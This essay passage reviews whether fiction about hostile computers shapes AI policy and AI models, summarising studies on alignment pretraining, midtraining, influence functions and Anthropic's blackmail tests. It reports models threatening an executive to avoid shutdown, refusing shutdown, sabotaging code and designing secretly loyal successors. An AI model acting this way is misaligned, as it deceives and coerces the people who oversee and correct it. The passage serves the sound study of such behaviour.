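Governments have since made some commitments about the danger that NSDD-145 left out. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty and includes no way to verify compliance. It also covers only the decision, so either country could still let AI interpret the warning data on which a president would rely. A president misled by that data could mistakenly order a nuclear attack, just as Colonel Grady mistakenly carries one out in *Fail-Safe*.

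The rules on other weapons are looser. The American Defense Department issued a directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not ban the weapons. How much protection this gives depends on what counts as "appropriate", since people also made the decision to fire the Patriot missile that hit the British Tornado. At the United Nations, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for further talks on autonomous weapons and three voted against, but the vote did not commit any country to a ban.

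None of these texts refers to a film or a novel, but fiction could still have influenced them. Reagan's directive does not mention *WarGames* either, yet Kaplan found people who remembered the President's question. Nobody has yet produced a similar account for the agreement between Biden and Xi. Participants in the campaign for a ban used the films themselves, so fiction clearly influenced the language of that debate, though this does not show whether it affected the outcome.

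The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerns the same subject, but fiction has no obvious influence on its central arguments. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August 2026 that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

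The judges in the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The government in *Colossus* has a similar worry when it seals the computer inside a mountain, though it fears foreign saboteurs rather than its supplier, as the Pentagon did. A maker who can still change a system after delivery might use that power to correct a dangerous fault or to interfere with a military operation. Whether the Pentagon should worry more about faults or interference depends on how reliable the models are and how far it trusts the company, and the film is not evidence about either.

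## What the stories may do to AI models trained on them

Large language models learn from novels, plot summaries and online arguments about fiction, so stories about rogue computers now reach AI systems as well as people. A model that has learned from many stories in which AIs such as AM and Skynet turn on people might act the same way when told that it is an AI. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this idea in a March 2025 essay and called it self-fulfilling misalignment.

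### How a story could shape a model

A model in pretraining has to learn how different kinds of characters tend to behave in order to predict how a story continues. At this stage it has no settled character and will continue a letter by a saint or a murderer. Post-training then teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. Turner hypothesizes that the model's picture of how an AI behaves still comes partly from pretraining, and that this picture influences its behavior in situations post-training did not cover.

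A model can pick up a behaviour from a description of it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a model on sentences stating that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, where a Claude 4 model in training sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from research transcripts the company had published.

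Turner also points out that much of the misbehaviour researchers find in AI models closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour. He told Transformer that this last explanation was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

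Models learn from a lot of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a finding by Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. That figure does not show how much the fiction affects a model compared with news or web forums.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to trace an AI assistant's reply to its sources in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The assistant had refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning, and they estimated which passages of pretraining text did most to make that reply likely. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, the top passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's *2010* in which HAL, a computer similar to the war computers in other stories, seems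 lonely as the crew prepares to leave. The next two passages, which had no AI in them, described a man close to death in a desert and a person struggling with chronic illness.

The researchers could search only a fraction of the text, and their method estimates the effect of very small changes to it. They also found that influence is usually spread over many passages. Passages about HAL may have contributed to the refusal, but passages about people who wanted to go on living apparently did too.

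### Training models with and without talk of AI

The direct way to test the hypothesis is to train several models that differ only in what they learn about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), using models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For a second model, they filtered out discussion of AI, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents, and repeated other text to fill the gap. A third model got the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, written by other AI models, in which AIs behave badly. A fourth got the ordinary text plus the same amount of synthetic documents in which AIs behave well. The synthetic documents took the form of research papers, news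 articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plots.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between a good and a bad action. In one, the model designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in the main set of 2,671 questions, but not those in a held-out set of 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, before and after post-training. It includes two more models that received synthetic documents only at the very end of pretraining. The figures after post-training are for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

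| What the model learned from | Main, before (%) | Held-out, before (%) | Main, after (%) | Held-out, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Bad examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Bad examples at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Good examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Good examples at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

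Good examples had by far the largest and most reliable effect, which carried over to questions the documents did not cover. Filtering also helped, but less after post-training.

The results for bad examples are harder to interpret. Spreading them throughout pretraining raised bad choices on the main questions from 45 to 51 per cent, but choosing at random would give 50. It had no effect on the held-out questions. After post-training, this model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that sees bad behaviour early in training may be easier to train out of it. Adding bad examples at the end of pretraining had a much stronger effect, and part of it remained after post-training.

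Published novels about killer computers are normally scattered through a model's pretraining text rather than concentrated at the end, so they resemble the bad examples that were spread throughout, whose harmful effect did not last.

The filtered model gives better evidence about the text that already exists, but fiction was only part of what the filter removed. The filter discarded any document that mentioned Skynet or HAL 9000, but also any that mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic or large language models, and many that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". Technical terms such as "machine learning" triggered it most often. One discarded document was a news report of a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. The improvement could have come from removing any of this material.

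The study includes one test of stories alone. The researchers rewrote out-of-copyright novels to include a kind AI, such as a cheerful and loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. They also tried nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character with an invented label in place of "AI". Both sets helped much less than the synthetic documents did. Much of a story's text describes scenery and other characters, and these stories seldom involved high-stakes choices like those in the test questions. The experiment shows that gentle stories do little to improve a small model, but it doesn't establish that frightening stories are harmless.

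The researchers trained each model only once, because every run cost about $35,000. They did not use the reasoning-focused training that leading companies now use. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than carrying out a plan.

### A larger model and a different result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, deals with some of these limits. Its researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of the good documents and another copy on 230,000 of the bad ones. A third copy got neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training because it might have hidden any difference between them.

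On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In most tests of conversation, however, the models trained on good and bad documents performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The model trained on bad documents did best on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. When the models carried out tasks on their own, the documents made no overall difference.

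A blackmail test was a partial exception. The model trained on good examples behaved better than the one trained on bad examples, but the latter behaved no worse than it would have without them. This fits poorly with the idea that reading about villainous AIs makes a model behave like one. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may draw a model's attention to the difference between good and bad behaviour, and so make later training work better, but says it has no good explanation.

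### The blackmail tests

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from Anthropic, which in 2025 tested models from several developers in a fictional company. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI monitoring the company's email learns that an executive named Kyle Johnson is about to shut the AI down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

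These figures do not measure how often AI models blackmail people in ordinary use. The researchers gave the models a goal, a threat and a means of blackmail, and deliberately made the scene vivid. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the aim was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", policymakers in particular. A scene designed for that purpose is likely to resemble a film, which would make it harder to tell whether films caused the behaviour.

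In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues consider three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour in the blackmail test. Post-training might have rewarded such behaviour directly. Training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, whereas in the test the model reads email and acts by itself. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. They write that science fiction most likely taught it what to expect.

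Some of their evidence supports this. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A system that had simply worked out the best means to its goal should have acted the same under any name. When the company repeated its safety training on a smaller model, bad behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, which suggests that this training did not cause the problem but could not fix it.

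Neither result shows that the problem began with fiction. The name may lower the rate only because safety training had become attached to "Claude", which would not explain why the rate is high without it. The repeated training also focused on safety, so it provides little evidence for or against the second explanation, that the problem is a side effect of training for other skills.

### What the remedy shows

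Anthropic's remedy was to train models on new documents before post-training. Some discussed its "constitution", a statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Others were stories in which an AI acts on those values and the narrator explains its reasons. Few involved blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In one experiment, training on a large set of both kinds cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Training on 14 million tokens of stories alone also reduced bad behaviour significantly. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test.

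Ars Technica reported the work under the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). Anthropic itself described the cause more broadly, as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which would also include news reports, forum posts and research on AI safety. The Next Web found the explanation plausible but doubted it was complete.

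One of Anthropic's most effective remedies for bad behaviour used no stories about AIs. It trained Claude on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios that closely resembled the test. Among those scenarios, examples of good behaviour alone reduced bad behaviour from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to 3 per cent. Teaching a model to reason about ethics may therefore help whether its bad habits came from science fiction or from somewhere else, so the remedy's success does not reveal their cause.

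In the experiment with stories alone, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on stories about good AIs with models trained on no stories. They did not test stories about good people or stories about bad AIs. This gap matters because, in OpenAI's results, bad examples often helped as much as good ones. The Anthropic researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter.

Other work confirms that such documents can steer a model but suggests the effect is fragile. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had learned from beforehand. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, taught a model about a fictional charter for sending out trading ships, then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which following the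 charter was also most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the training decisions to favour profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation.

The influence of bad stories should be just as fragile. If a few contrary examples can overcome the effect of many good documents, they can presumably also overcome the effect of stories about HAL and Skynet, provided that developers include the right kind of examples. On this view, the gap in Claude 4's safety training did more damage than the stories that may have filled it.

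### Other possible causes

A reader who writes science fiction, commenting on Transformer's article, argued that the hypothesis has cause and effect backwards. In this reader's view, AIs in stories resist being switched off because resistance makes sense for almost any goal, and real AIs would discover this without learning it from fiction. The blackmail tests offer some support. In one example, a model with the goal of serving American interests reasoned that it could not do so if it were decommissioned, and concluded that it had to prevent this. But the model could have learned to reason this way from fiction, so the transcript alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

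Models do not seem to simply copy fictional AIs' choices when placed in the same scenes. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a model recall decisions by robots and AIs in 824 works and turn them into questions. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgements 21.2 per cent of the time, while the model's own matched 79.4 per cent. With written rules derived from the stories, the model reached 95.8 per cent. It preferred to hold fire and talk to people when given Skynet's decision to launch.

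This is evidence against simple copying, but the model was answering questions about what to do, which is where safety training works best. The human-labelled test also had only 51 questions. Some of the rules still reflected the stories they came from. One, taken from the play *R.U.R.*, forbade a robot from starting violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense".

Training data can cause behaviour that it does not resemble. For example, training on outdated bird names can make a model answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of various sets of training data. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Resemblance is a poor guide to which text is responsible for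 a behaviour, even when a blackmailing AI reminds people of HAL.

A perfect score on the blackmail test would still leave other misbehaviour to explain. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Fiction may not explain at least the last of these, since fictional computers are not known for coaching whistleblowers.

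### An experiment that would isolate the fiction

None of these studies separates fiction from news and safety research, and none examines stories about war computers. To find out whether existing fiction affects models, researchers would have to train four otherwise identical models: one on the full training data, one with stories about dangerous AIs removed, one with the same amount of news and research about dangerous AIs removed, and one with the same amount of unrelated text removed.

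A fifth model, trained on the same stories with a human villain in place of each machine, would be the most informative. Colossus, for example, would become a general who seizes the missiles. If this model behaved as badly as the first, the cause would be the plots, not the idea that AIs in particular act this way. Another model could be trained on stories in which only the war computers were replaced with humans.

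Each model would need several training runs, because chance affects the result. If repeated runs typically differed by 5 percentage points, five runs of each model would leave a margin of error of about 6 points on any comparison. If each run cost as much as one of the models that Tice and colleagues trained, 25 runs would cost about $875,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. But models of that size are too weak to carry out a blackmail plot, so the researchers would have to repeat the most promising comparison on a larger model.

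The tests should present the same choice in different styles. In one, officers rush to disconnect a computer that controls missiles. In another, a dull office memo announces that a scheduling program will be retired on Friday. If the model is playing a role it learned from stories, removing those stories from its training data should improve its behaviour mostly in the first test. If it is reasoning from its goal, it should resist shutdown about equally in both, and removing the stories should change little.

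### Whether writers should tell different stories

Some people are already proposing and funding remedies, though it is not yet known whether stories about hostile AI make models behave badly. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which advanced AI escapes control, has suggested that such an effect could be good news, because developers could give an AI a million stories about AIs that cooperate with people. Transformer reports that one organisation received $5,000 to explore an "AI fiction publishing house" that would produce such stories. Developers could also filter out stories about AI villains, or label them as bad examples during pretraining so that the model learns to recognise such characters without imitating them.

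All of these measures work better for developers than for novelists, who control only the contents of a single book. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, about one part in four million of the text that Tice and colleagues used. Their synthetic documents about bad AIs were as long as nearly 40,000 such novels and, spread throughout pretraining, did no lasting harm. Anthropic got a significant improvement from stories as long as about 100 novels, because it could choose what they contained and when the model learned from them.

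A helpful story could still include the danger. In many of the good documents Tice and colleagues used, the AI considers doing something harmful and decides against it. The researchers think this may be why adding good examples worked better than filtering out bad ones, since the model trained on filtered data had hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice.

It is also unclear which stories set a good example. The robots in Dick's "The Defenders" keep the peace by deceiving and imprisoning the people they serve. A model might learn restraint from them, or it might learn to deceive its operators for their own good. Anthropic avoids this problem by writing its stories to fit a stated set of values, which suits training data but would severely restrict fiction. Human readers would also lose something if writers dropped their warnings for the sake of AI models, as Reagan's question about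 *WarGames* suggests.
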